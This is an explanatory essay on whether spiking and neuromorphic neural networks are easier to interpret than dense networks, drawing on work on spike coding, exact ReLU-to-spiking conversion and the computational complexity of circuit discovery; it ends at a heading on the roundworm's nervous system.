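# Are spiking and neuromorphic networks easier to interpret than dense networks?

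## What spiking networks are and what it means to interpret a network

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose units communicate by brief, identical pulses. Each unit accumulates input over time and sends a pulse, or spike, only when its running total crosses a threshold. The design imitates nerve cells, which signal with short electrical impulses. Engineers study these networks mainly because they hope to save energy, especially on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits copy features of nervous systems.

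By contrast, most artificial networks now in use are dense. Most units in one layer connect to most units in the next, and they pass on continuous values such as 0.37. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are the main example. People can inspect every number inside a transformer and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand.

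Some researchers expect spiking networks to be easier to interpret because their signals are discrete events and few units are active at any moment, but few people have checked. De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues call research on interpreting these networks "almost non-existent" in their paper on *SVEBI*, a method for interpreting spiking image classifiers. Checking requires a clear picture of what a spiking unit does and a standard for what counts as having interpreted a network.

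### From a continuous unit to a spiking one

A unit in a dense network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit has no memory of its own, so a ReLU unit with a weighted sum of 0.4 returns 0.4 however often the input is repeated.

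A spiking unit starts from the same weighted sum but adds it to a store, the membrane potential. The most common model in trained networks is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. At each time step *t* its potential *U* follows the rule

U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − S[t−1]θ

At each step, the unit keeps a fraction β of its old potential, the rest leaks away, and the weighted input WX[t] is added. If the unit fired on the previous step (S[t−1] = 1), the potential also drops by the threshold θ. The unit then fires if U[t] exceeds θ. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule from the equation for a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. The comparison between a neuron and such a circuit goes back to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 timed how long a current took to make a frog's leg twitch.

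Take β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a constant weighted input of 0.4, starting from an empty store:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 2, for instance, the potential is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.76. At step 4, 1 is subtracted because the unit has just spiked, so the potential is 0.9 × 1.084 + 0.4 − 1, or about 0.38. The unit keeps firing at every third step for as long as the input lasts. The output varies under a constant input because the output also depends on history. An observer who sees only the spikes cannot tell step 1 from step 2, although the unit is much closer to firing at step 2. Because of the leak, a constant input of 0.1 pushes the potential towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 but never past it, so the unit never fires.

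The all-or-none step has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold, where its slope is undefined, so gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, provides no information about how to change the weights. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) introduced a wide engineering audience to surrogate-gradient training, which keeps the step when the network runs but replaces its slope with that of a smooth curve when computing gradients. The resulting gradients are therefore not the network's true ones.

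### Reading a spike train

All spikes are identical, so any information has to lie in how many there are, when they occur and which units send them. A rate code represents a value by the number of spikes in a period, while a timing code represents it by when a spike occurs. In a timing code called time-to-first-spike, a bright pixel produces an early spike and a dark pixel produces a late one or none. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, list four common schemes: the firing rate of one unit over time, the firing rate of a population, temporal firing patterns, and latency.

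The meaning of a spike train depends on which code is in use. For example, a classifier might have two output units, "cat" and "dog", both with β = 0.9 and θ = 1. The cat unit receives 0.4 at every step and fires at steps 3, 6 and 9. The dog unit receives a single input of 1.2 at step 1, fires immediately, falls to 0.08 and never fires again. Over nine steps, the classifier's answer is cat if the unit with the most spikes wins, but dog if the first unit to spike wins. Both rules are standard, and *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) gives formulas for each.

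Neculae, Rhodes and Brown (2020), in *Ensembles of Spiking Neural Networks*, call the raw output of spiking units uninterpretable and warn that a different decoding method can produce a different outcome. *Equivalence of approximation by networks of single- and multi-spike neurons* (2026) likewise includes encoding and decoding in its definition of the function a network computes on a task. That function is D ∘ f ∘ E, where an encoder E turns data into spikes, the network f turns spikes into spikes, and a decoder D turns the resulting spikes into an answer such as "cat" or "dog".

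An engineer chooses the code for the output layer, but the code in the layers before it emerges from training and may use spike counts, timing or some mixture. Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, tested whether networks trained with surrogate gradients can use timing. They took two collections of spoken words converted to spikes and deleted spikes until each input neuron fired the same number of times in every recording. A conventional network that saw only the counts then scored at chance, 5% on one collection and 2.8% on the other. Spiking networks scored 23% and 15%, and versions that could learn transmission delays scored 48% and 33%. These scores are modest, but because the counts were equal, any accuracy above chance had to come from timing. In a further test on spoken digits, shifting all of a neuron's spikes together reduced accuracy more than jittering each spike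 separately, so the networks seem to have relied mostly on the relative timing of different neurons.

The code also affects how much information an analyst loses by averaging over time. In image classifiers described in *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the activity of a rate-coded network looked much the same at nearly every pair of time steps, with similarities of 0.7 to 1.0. The similarities were far lower in a latency-coded network, so an average over time would represent its activity poorly, though it would be reasonably accurate for the rate-coded network. Neuroscientists disagree about which code to expect. According to Eshraghian and colleagues, some researchers reject rate codes entirely, while others think both codes coexist on different timescales.

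### Four contrasts that are easy to confuse

"Dense" can mean either "not spiking" or "not sparse", and the spiking networks that people find readable are often also small or built by hand. Spiking, sparsity, small size or hand design might therefore explain why one network is easier to read than another.

Spiking and continuous networks differ in the signals their units send, and the difference can be slight. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues build on established an exact mapping between one class of ReLU networks and networks whose units fire at most once. The weights carry over, and a larger value becomes an earlier spike. If two networks can be translated into each other this way, it is hard to see how one could contain a simpler algorithm than the other.

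A network can be sparse in its activity, with few units active at any moment, or in its connections, with each unit connected to few others. Neither kind of sparsity implies the other, and neither requires spikes. Most units in a ReLU network, for example, can be at zero. Zhao and colleagues' language models have very sparse activity, with at most one spike per unit in each time window, but they keep the densely connected layers of the transformers BERT and GPT-2, whose architecture they use.

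How much interpretation a network needs also depends on whether its weights were designed or trained. A person who designs a network by hand knows what the parts are for before the network runs, but training doesn't provide that knowledge. This is true whether the network is a transformer or a spiking network. For example, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first and two count duplicates. They then built each algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, so they already knew how those transformers worked.

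Size is the easiest of the four to overlook. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that linear models and decision trees, the textbook examples of transparency, become opaque when they are large enough, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a deep tree. Spiking networks also vary widely in size. Yu and colleagues gave one of their test networks three hidden units so that they could read it directly, while Zhao and colleagues' largest network has 1.5 billion parameters. The three-unit network could be easy to read simply because it is small, so its readability would be little evidence that spikes make a network easier to interpret.

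### Features, circuits and superposition

In interpretability work, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that carries out an identifiable part of the computation, such as combining several curve features into a more complex shape.

Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, which makes the networks harder to interpret. One cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, as overlapping patterns of activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number *h* = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, *h* is 1; if only the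 second, −1; if neither, 0. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, that happens in one input in ten thousand. A purely linear decoder does much worse, recovering only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Whether the features can be read therefore depends on the decoder as well as the network.

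A network can have polysemantic units without superposition. If two units each store one feature and the pattern is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features. The features' directions remain orthogonal, and rotating back restores one feature per unit. An analyst who looks at one unit at a time would see mixed responses with or without superposition.

### Four tests of understanding

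Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so a claim that one kind of network is more interpretable than another needs a stated standard. The four criteria used here are whether a person can trace the computation, name what the parts do, predict the effect of an intervention, and give a description much shorter than the network itself.

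Tracing is what Lipton calls simulatability: someone takes the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, steps through every calculation to the output. It is the test that open access to a network helps with most. How little it settles is easy to see in a network of two spiking units, A and B. Neither leaks (β = 1), both have a threshold of 1, and both start with a potential of 0.25. A receives pulses from outside and B receives A's spikes, each with a weight of 0.5. That is the whole network, and here is everything it does over eight pulses:

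| Pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's potential | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| B's potential | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Anyone can check these numbers with the rule given earlier. But the listing doesn't show what role A plays, let us predict the effect of an untried change, or condense the network's activity. We can do all three by describing the network as a counter that fires on every fourth pulse, with A tracking whether the number of pulses is odd or even and B doing the same for A's spikes. From this description, we can predict that starting A at 0.75 will make B fire one pulse early, at pulses 3 and 7, because A begins as if it had already counted one pulse. The description stays just as short for larger networks. A chain of twenty such units fires once every 1,048,576 pulses,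 which would be impractical to trace by hand.

Naming the parts of a network that nobody designed is hard. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The usual evidence for a unit's name is that an analyst can decode the named property from the unit's activity. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that a network may never use what an analyst can decode. Language models, for example, encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Names also may not be unique. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

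Interventions help if one predicts the result first. Anyone with full access can change a weight, rerun the network and see what happens, but this shows no more understanding than watching it run the first time. The most common intervention is ablation, which silences a component. In the counting network, silencing A stops B from ever firing again. That result fits the true account, but it fits equally well with the idea that A merely relays pulses to B. Changing A's starting potential distinguishes the two. Hu and colleagues give a biological example of the same problem. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers, because the sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, sensibly proposes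 treating what an analysis suggests as a hypothesis, and counting it as understanding only when a new experiment supports it.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, held that meaningful understanding of a network requires a compact description. They observed that they had every weight and every elementary operation of an image classifier and still could not say how it told a cat from a dog. Tic-tac-toe, by comparison, has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Researchers have since traced circuits for particular tasks in language models, but Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, still find that complete knowledge of the low-level components leaves a network's behaviour opaque. They measure an explanation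 by adding its length to the length of the corrections needed to recover what the network does. A brief explanation that leaves out most of the behaviour therefore gains nothing, because it needs long corrections.

No one yet knows whether short descriptions exist for the networks people care about. Lindsay thinks it is reasonable to expect at least something shorter than a list of all weights and activity values. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful. They argue that most of what a capable network stores comes from a complicated world, and that no principle yields facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them. If they are right, part of the difficulty comes from the task, and replacing continuous units with spiking ones would not remove it.

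## The argument that spiking networks are transparent, tested by theory

The case for calling spiking networks transparent combines four premises:

1. Spikes are discrete events, so an observer can list them.
2. Few units are active at once, so the list stays short.
3. Each unit is a fixed part with a meaning of its own.
4. The network as a whole is a state machine. It has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input.

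If all of this held in a useful sense, someone could write out a network's states and rules and read them like a flowchart. Different people hold different parts of the argument, and some were not writing about spikes.

### Where the premises come from

In the course outline *Brain-Inspired Spiking Neural Network Systems for Explainable and Life-Long Learning*, Kasabov (2022) asks for AI systems that people can interpret at any phase of their learning. The course teaches NeuCube, a brain-inspired spiking architecture, and a way to extract "time-space rules" from it after training. Kasabov calls this "opening the cube".

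In *Deep Learning of Explainable EEG Patterns as Dynamic Spatiotemporal Clusters and Rules*, Doborjeh, Doborjeh and colleagues (2021), including Kasabov, trained a spiking network on electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from 21 healthy people and 18 people who used opiates. As the network learned, its units formed clusters that changed in size and shape. The researchers matched the clusters to EEG channels and extracted rules meant to explain why the network put a person in one group or the other. Selecting the most informative EEG features also raised classification accuracy to 92%.

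The units in this network are easier to name than most because neighbouring clusters correspond to neighbouring EEG channels. That correspondence comes from how the data enter the network, and a non-spiking network could have it too. The 92% measures how well the system classifies people, not whether the rules correctly predict what the network would do after someone changed it.

The state-machine premise is stated most clearly in an essay about networks that do not spike. *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, gives three reasons why transformers are hard to read. They have no well-defined state between words, their weights are continuous, and their dense matrices let every input affect every output a little. The essay proposes returning to recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read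 text piece by piece and carry a state forward. Every weight would be −1, 0 or 1, with most at 0, and every activation would be 0 or 1. Standard tools for simplifying logic could then turn the network into a finite-state machine made of logic gates, which the author expects to be far easier to understand than a transformer.

This is a proposal, and no network was trained to test it. The author suspects that the simplified circuit would separate into mostly independent modules, but calls this only a "vague intuition". One commenter replied that a network with coarser values would need many more units to match the best models and would be no easier to interpret.

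### The case against

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, another LessWrong essay, argues that synchronous matrix operations are the most interpretable known way to build general intelligence. It claims that a system that relied on spike timing would be "a nightmare to interpret", because its neurons would fire in bundles at different times, and asynchronous systems are almost always harder to follow than synchronous ones.

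The essay includes no experiment to support this objection, which doesn't apply to every spiking network. The leaky integrate-and-fire units described earlier all update together at each time step, so an analyst can stop the network at any step and read every potential. The objection is stronger for hardware whose units fire whenever they are ready.

The essay also argues that the difficulty comes from what a model has to know. Any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent much of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand no matter what it was built from. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's view that most of what a capable network stores comes from a complicated world. The argument is a good reason to expect any architecture to need a long description, but a weaker reason to think architecture makes no difference. A network that packs two features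 into one number is harder to read than one that keeps them apart, and the complexity of the world doesn't determine which of these a network does.

Resembling the brain does not make a system easy to understand either. Engineers can copy a mechanism from the brain accurately enough for it to work in simulation without knowing what it contributes.

### What calling a network a state machine tells us

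The link between neurons and state machines is as old as the study of artificial neurons. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as all-or-none threshold units and showed that networks of them can carry out logical operations. Stephen Kleene proved in 1956 that such networks recognise exactly the same sets of input sequences as finite-state machines. Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* showed how to build a network of threshold units for any finite-state machine.

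Unlike those early units, modern spiking units carry a potential from one time step to the next. Kwisthout, Diehl and Donselaar (2026), in *Neuromorphic complexity theory*, note that if the potential can take any value between reset and threshold, the network has infinitely many configurations. But if the potentials and weights have a fixed precision, a finite-state machine can simulate the network. Digital hardware has fixed precision, so a spiking network running on it is a finite-state machine.

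We learn very little from this. Ten spiking units whose potentials are stored as 8-bit numbers have 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible configurations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, because each potential has 256 possible values. A computer that listed a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years.

The same count applies to a dense recurrent network of ten units with 8-bit activations. The essay on sparse trinary weighted RNNs itself notes that rounding an ordinary RNN's state to discrete values turns it into a proper finite-state machine. Even a transformer with a fixed context window fits the definition, if the text in the window counts as its state. Since all of these networks can be described as finite-state machines, that description can't explain why one would be easier to interpret than another.

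Izhikevich (2025), who promotes spiking networks for their efficiency, reaches a similar view in *Spiking Manifesto*. He proposes replacing the matrix multiplications in AI models with look-up tables. Each table compares the spike times of a few pairs of units and uses the results to select a row. One of his recurrent networks has 64 tables with ten comparisons each, so there are 2⁶⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹², possible combinations of rows. He remarks that with so many states, comparing the network to a finite-state machine "might not be useful".

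A network can have many possible configurations and still be easy to understand. With 8-bit potentials, the two-unit counter in the previous section would have 65,536 possible configurations, but it visits only five of them when a pulse arrives at every step. The starting configuration and the one reached after four pulses lead to the same later behavior, so they can count as one state. That leaves four states, which represent zero, one, two or three pulses since the last output spike.

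Some networks are easy to describe even though none of their states can be merged. For example, a row of twenty units in which each passes its spike to the next, one step later, has 2²⁰ states, over a million. No two can be merged, because any difference between them shows up in the output within twenty steps. Yet "it repeats its input twenty steps late" describes the network completely. An analyst needs a small set of meaningful variables that together specify the state, such as a count or a record of recent inputs. Engineers who design a state machine choose those variables in advance, but a trained network may have none that a person would recognise.

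### Turning a dense network into a spiking one

One way to test whether spikes make networks easier to interpret is to take a dense network that nobody understands, convert it exactly into a spiking one, and check whether it is easier to understand. Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Exact Mapping From ReLU Networks to Spiking Neural Networks* that such a conversion exists for deep ReLU networks trained in the usual way. The conversion replaces each ReLU unit with one integrate-and-fire unit that has no leak, without changing the network's outputs.

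The conversion uses time-to-first-spike coding. Each layer has a time window, and a unit's value is the time left in the window when it fires. The main obstacle is that a spiking unit cannot undo a spike. Suppose a unit's positive inputs add up to 0.8 and its negative inputs to −1.0. A ReLU unit would return zero, but a spiking unit might fire before the negative inputs arrived. The conversion therefore makes every layer wait until the previous layer's window has closed.

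A variant from Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2023), in *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, is the easiest to follow by hand. While the previous layer is firing, each incoming spike changes the slope of the unit's potential by the weight of its connection. A spike that arrives with time *x* left in the window therefore adds *w* × *x* to the potential by the time the window closes. At that moment the potential equals the weighted sum Σ*wx*, exactly the quantity a ReLU unit computes. The potential then rises at a constant slope of 1 until it reaches the threshold θ. If the unit's own window runs from t_min to t_max, it fires at

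t = t_min + θ − Σ*wx*

and its value, the time left in its window, is

t_max − t = Σ*wx* + (t_max − t_min − θ).

The part in brackets does not depend on the input and acts as the ReLU unit's bias. If the unit has not reached its threshold by t_max, it does not spike and its value is zero, which matches the ReLU unit's output.

For example, suppose two input units have the values 0.8 and 0.3 and connect to a third unit with weights of 1 and −1. A ReLU unit with no bias would return 0.5. In the spiking version, the input window runs from time 0 to time 1, so the inputs fire at times 0.2 and 0.7. The third unit's potential starts rising at time 0.2, reaches 0.5 at time 0.7, then stays level because the negative input cancels the slope. It rises again from time 1 and reaches the threshold of 1 at time 1.5, when the unit fires. The unit's window closes at time 2, 0.5 after the spike, so the spike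 represents the value 0.5. If we swap the two input values, the potential at time 1 is −0.5. It would reach the threshold only at time 2.5, after the window has closed, so the unit does not fire.

The 2022 conversion lost no accuracy on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Places365. Whenever the dense network misclassifies an image, the spiking network makes the same mistake. Stanojevic and colleagues wanted to save energy and did not discuss interpretability, but their result implies fairly directly that replacing continuous signals with spikes makes no unit easier to interpret. If a ReLU unit responds to both cats and cars, the corresponding spiking unit fires early for both. Superposition also carries over, because a layer's spike times are the dense layer's activations subtracted from a constant. Any decoder that works on one network works on the other after that subtraction.

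The conversion also bears on the premise that few units in a spiking network are active at once. In the networks of Stanojevic and colleagues, a unit fires before its deadline exactly when its ReLU twin has a non-zero output. These networks can run with fewer than 0.3 spikes per unit, so a dense twin would have fewer than 30% of its units active on average. Any help that sparse activity gives an analyst would therefore be available in both networks.

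### Networks trained as spiking networks

A dense network can be converted exactly into a spiking one, so spikes alone don't make a network easy to interpret. Networks trained as spiking networks from the start might still be easier to interpret, because training could lead them to different and more orderly solutions than a dense network would find.

The 2023 paper closes most of this gap for one type of network. In the variant with a constant slope of 1, the spiking weights and the ReLU weights are identical, and Stanojevic and colleagues showed that gradient descent changes both sets in the same way at every step. Starting from the same weights, an eight-layer spiking network and its equivalent ReLU network had the same training curve on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training such a network with spikes from the start would therefore produce the same features in the same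 units as training the dense one.

The same experiment also shows why the result may not hold for spiking networks in general. In an earlier version of the spiking unit, the final slope depends on the unit's incoming weights. That version can represent the same functions, but each training step changes them differently, and the network's training curve diverged from the dense network's. If such a small change to the unit alters the outcome of training, then leaks, repeated spikes, recurrent connections and learned delays could alter it much more. Yu and colleagues' networks, which used the relative timing of different neurons, are another reason to expect differences. The theory doesn't show whether those differences make a network easier or harder to understand.

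### Do thresholds give units a meaning?

The threshold in a spiking network gives some reason to treat the individual unit as the natural part to study, but ReLU gives the same reason in a dense network. In a purely linear layer, an analyst can rotate the activity, mixing all the units together, and rotate it back later without changing the result. Neither a threshold nor ReLU allows this. Suppose two ReLU units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, so they return 1 and 0. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of the original 1 and 0. The individual units are therefore real parts of the calculation in both kinds of network.

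A spike can be a real part of the calculation without standing for one thing. A unit with a threshold of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6 from both a "cat" input and a "car" input fires for either one, so its spike means "cat or car", and later units have to separate the two cases. Memory makes the spike more ambiguous. In the earlier example of a leaky unit with a threshold of 1, a single input of 1.2 caused a spike at once, and a repeated input of 0.4 caused an identical spike two steps later.

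All-or-none signals rule out the scheme described earlier, in which one number stores two features as 1 and −1, because it needs three values (1, 0 and −1) and a spiking unit has only two at any one step. A commenter on *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs* and the essay's author disagreed about how much this matters for a whole network. The commenter argued that coarser values make it harder to store more features than there are units, because the features interfere with one another. The author replied that *n* binary units can still hold more than *n* features, provided that few features are present at once. Twenty binary units have over a million possible patterns of activity, so there are at least enough patterns for this. Neither side had measurements, and the author hoped to collect some.

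### The order of sixty spikes

Spike timing further increases the number of patterns a network can produce. Izhikevich considers sixty neurons that each fire once within a certain period. There is only one pattern if just the number of spikes matters, but if their order matters there are 60! (60 × 59 × 58 × … × 1), or about 8.3 × 10⁸¹, which he points out is more than the number of particles in the visible universe.

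The number of usable patterns depends on how finely the network can distinguish spike times. If it can distinguish only 16 moments within the period, it can't tell many firing orders apart, and 16⁶⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁷², patterns remain. If it can distinguish 100 moments, there are 10¹²⁰ patterns, more than the number of firing orders, because the gaps between spikes now carry information as well.

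Izhikevich presents these numbers as an advantage, since a small network would never run out of ways to represent things. They could also make the network hard to analyze, because a complete list of spikes is easy to make but doesn't show which differences in timing affect the output. Sixty neurons form 1,770 pairs, and the order in which the neurons in any pair fire may or may not matter.

However, these numbers are not evidence that spiking networks are harder to read than dense ones. Sixty dense units with 8-bit activations have 256⁶⁰ possible patterns, about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴, which exceeds 60! many times over. Izhikevich gets a much smaller figure for dense networks because he counts only patterns that are nearly at right angles to one another, which a linear operation can separate cleanly. Both kinds of network have far more possible patterns than anyone could examine, even though spikes are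 discrete.

Izhikevich's own design shows how a network can ignore most of the possibilities. One example table records only whether unit 1 fires later than unit 2, unit 2 later than unit 3, and unit 3 later than unit 5. The three results determine which of eight rows is used, and the network adds the numbers in that row to the next layer's spike times. An analyst can see exactly which comparisons count, which makes the computation easier to trace. But the pairs are chosen at random before training, so there is no reason for a row to correspond to anything a person would name. Izhikevich also expects one comparison to serve in many patterns. He imagines one firing order of two neurons taking part in the patterns for "king", "boy" and "son", and the reverse order in those for "queen", "girl" and "daughter". Such a comparison is informative only in combination with others, much like a polysemantic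 unit.

### How much computing an explanation takes

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its models take less computing to answer. The models it considers take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. If a journal used such a model to reject papers, an author might ask for the smallest set of changes that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else is true of it.

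They compared free binary decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons and multi-layer ReLU networks:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most *k* inputs that flips the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these given inputs guarantee the answer? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
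| Do some *k* inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe none exists. For a coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder still, and #P-complete questions require counting the solutions.

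The perceptron column is relevant to spiking networks because a perceptron is a single threshold unit. Questions about one such unit are mostly easy. Suppose it has weights of 3, 2 and 1, fires if the sum is at least 3, and currently has all three inputs on. To find the fewest input changes that stop it firing, we turn inputs off, largest weight first. Turning off the first leaves a sum of 3, so the unit still fires. Turning off the second as well leaves 1, so the answer is two changes. No such shortcut works in general for a network of many units, so an analyst may understand every unit perfectly and still be unable to answer simple questions about the whole network.

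With inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes 1 − *x* acts as a NOT gate, and one that adds two inputs and subtracts 1 acts as an AND gate. These gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so a ReLU network can encode any logic puzzle by outputting 1 when its input is a solution. Finding an input that makes the network output 1 can therefore be as hard as solving the puzzle.

Spiking networks can contain the same puzzles. Kwisthout and colleagues showed how to build any logic circuit with *t* gates from at most *t* + 1 spiking units, with spikes for 1 and silence for 0. They do not discuss explanation, but their construction implies that finding an input that makes a chosen unit fire is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. They also proved that if an ordinary computer sets up a spiking network in polynomial time, and the network then runs for polynomial time,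 the two together can solve exactly the problems that the computer could solve alone in polynomial time. In the proof, the computer goes through the units one by one at each time step and works out which of them fire. Tracing a spiking network on one given input therefore takes little computation, but questions about all the inputs it might receive can take much more.

This complicates the plan in *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs*, whose author hopes to turn a language model into logic gates and then apply SAT solvers, programs that search for inputs satisfying a logical formula. These questions are hard to answer for large circuits of logic gates, and the author concedes that the solvers may struggle with millions of connections.

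### Searching for circuits

Mechanistic interpretability usually concerns a network's internal parts, so the computation needed to find circuits is even more relevant. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this task for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of ReLU network in the table above. One version is to find a small set of units that reproduces the network's behaviour without the rest. Another is to find units that would break the behaviour if silenced.

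Many of these tasks are NP-hard or worse, even for shallow networks, and accepting approximate answers often does not help. Whether depth matters seems to depend on the question being asked about the network, because Barceló and colleagues reached a more hopeful result for one such question. They found that the smallest input change that alters the answer is easier to find in a 6-layer network than in a 36-layer one, given limits on the precision of the weights and a standard assumption in complexity theory.

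*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had earlier proved a similar result, that explaining minds through their neural circuits, even approximately, would remain intractable if every practical obstacle disappeared. The proof treats neural circuits as general graphs, however, and Adolfi and colleagues say that we can't use it to draw conclusions about circuit discovery in artificial networks.

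Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example that shows why searching for circuits is tricky even when every signal is a clean 0 or 1. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the units are on:

| Unit | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On when | x₂ is 1 | x₁ is 1 | x₁ is 1 | x₁ and x₂ differ | x₁ and x₂ differ | never |

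The units v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is x₂. An analyst who deletes units one at a time can remove only v₆. Deleting any one of the other five changes the output, so all five look essential. Yet v₁ alone is enough, because each cancelling pair can be deleted together without changing the output. The pair v₂ and v₄ also gives the right output by a different route, which needs both units. The network therefore has no single correct circuit even though its signals are discrete, and silencing one unit at a time can mislead an analyst about which units matter.

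### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no method answers the question quickly for every possible network. A particular trained network may be far easier to analyse than the puzzles used in the proofs, because training isn't designed to hide anything. Small networks can also be easy because a computer can test every subset of their units. A network of 20 units has about a million subsets, but a network of 100 units has about 10³⁰, which is too many to test.

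Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a model's answer is NP-complete even for decision trees, which have a reputation for transparency. A model can therefore be easy to follow even when some questions about it are computationally hard to answer. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the definitive one for interpretability, and they recommend studying which features of real models make explanation easier or harder.

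Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about real networks to assume anything more favourable. They also believe that their results fit the failures of current methods in experiments, such as circuits that match a network on the tested inputs but fail on others. This is plausible, but such failures could also come from poor methods.

It is quicker to find a working circuit that contains at least one unit known to be essential, even if other units are superfluous. An analyst puts the units in any order and removes them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more unit breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million units. However, each test can take a lot of computation, and the resulting circuit may still be far too large to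 understand.

Hadad and colleagues used verification software, which proves statements about whole ranges of inputs at once, to find circuits in standard image classifiers. The software could certify that a circuit agreed with the full network, within a set tolerance, for every image in a small region around each test image. Circuits chosen by sampling did much worse, and tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the network. The classifiers were small by current standards, but the results show that worst-case hardness does not rule out proofs about trained networks.

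Verification can be exact for ReLU networks because their functions consist of straight-line pieces. Software that verifies ReLU networks could in principle also verify a time-to-first-spike network that has an exact ReLU equivalent, since a proof about one would carry over to the other. Stanojevic and colleagues' mapping does not cover networks with leaky units, repeated spikes and recurrent connections, so those would need their own verification methods.

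## Small nervous systems whose wiring is known: the worm and the crab stomach circuit

The hardness results in the previous section concern worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to explain. Biologists have tried for forty years to explain one network, the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Individual worms share the same set of neurons, so each neuron has a name, such as AVA or ASH, and laboratories can pool results from many animals.

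### The first wiring diagram

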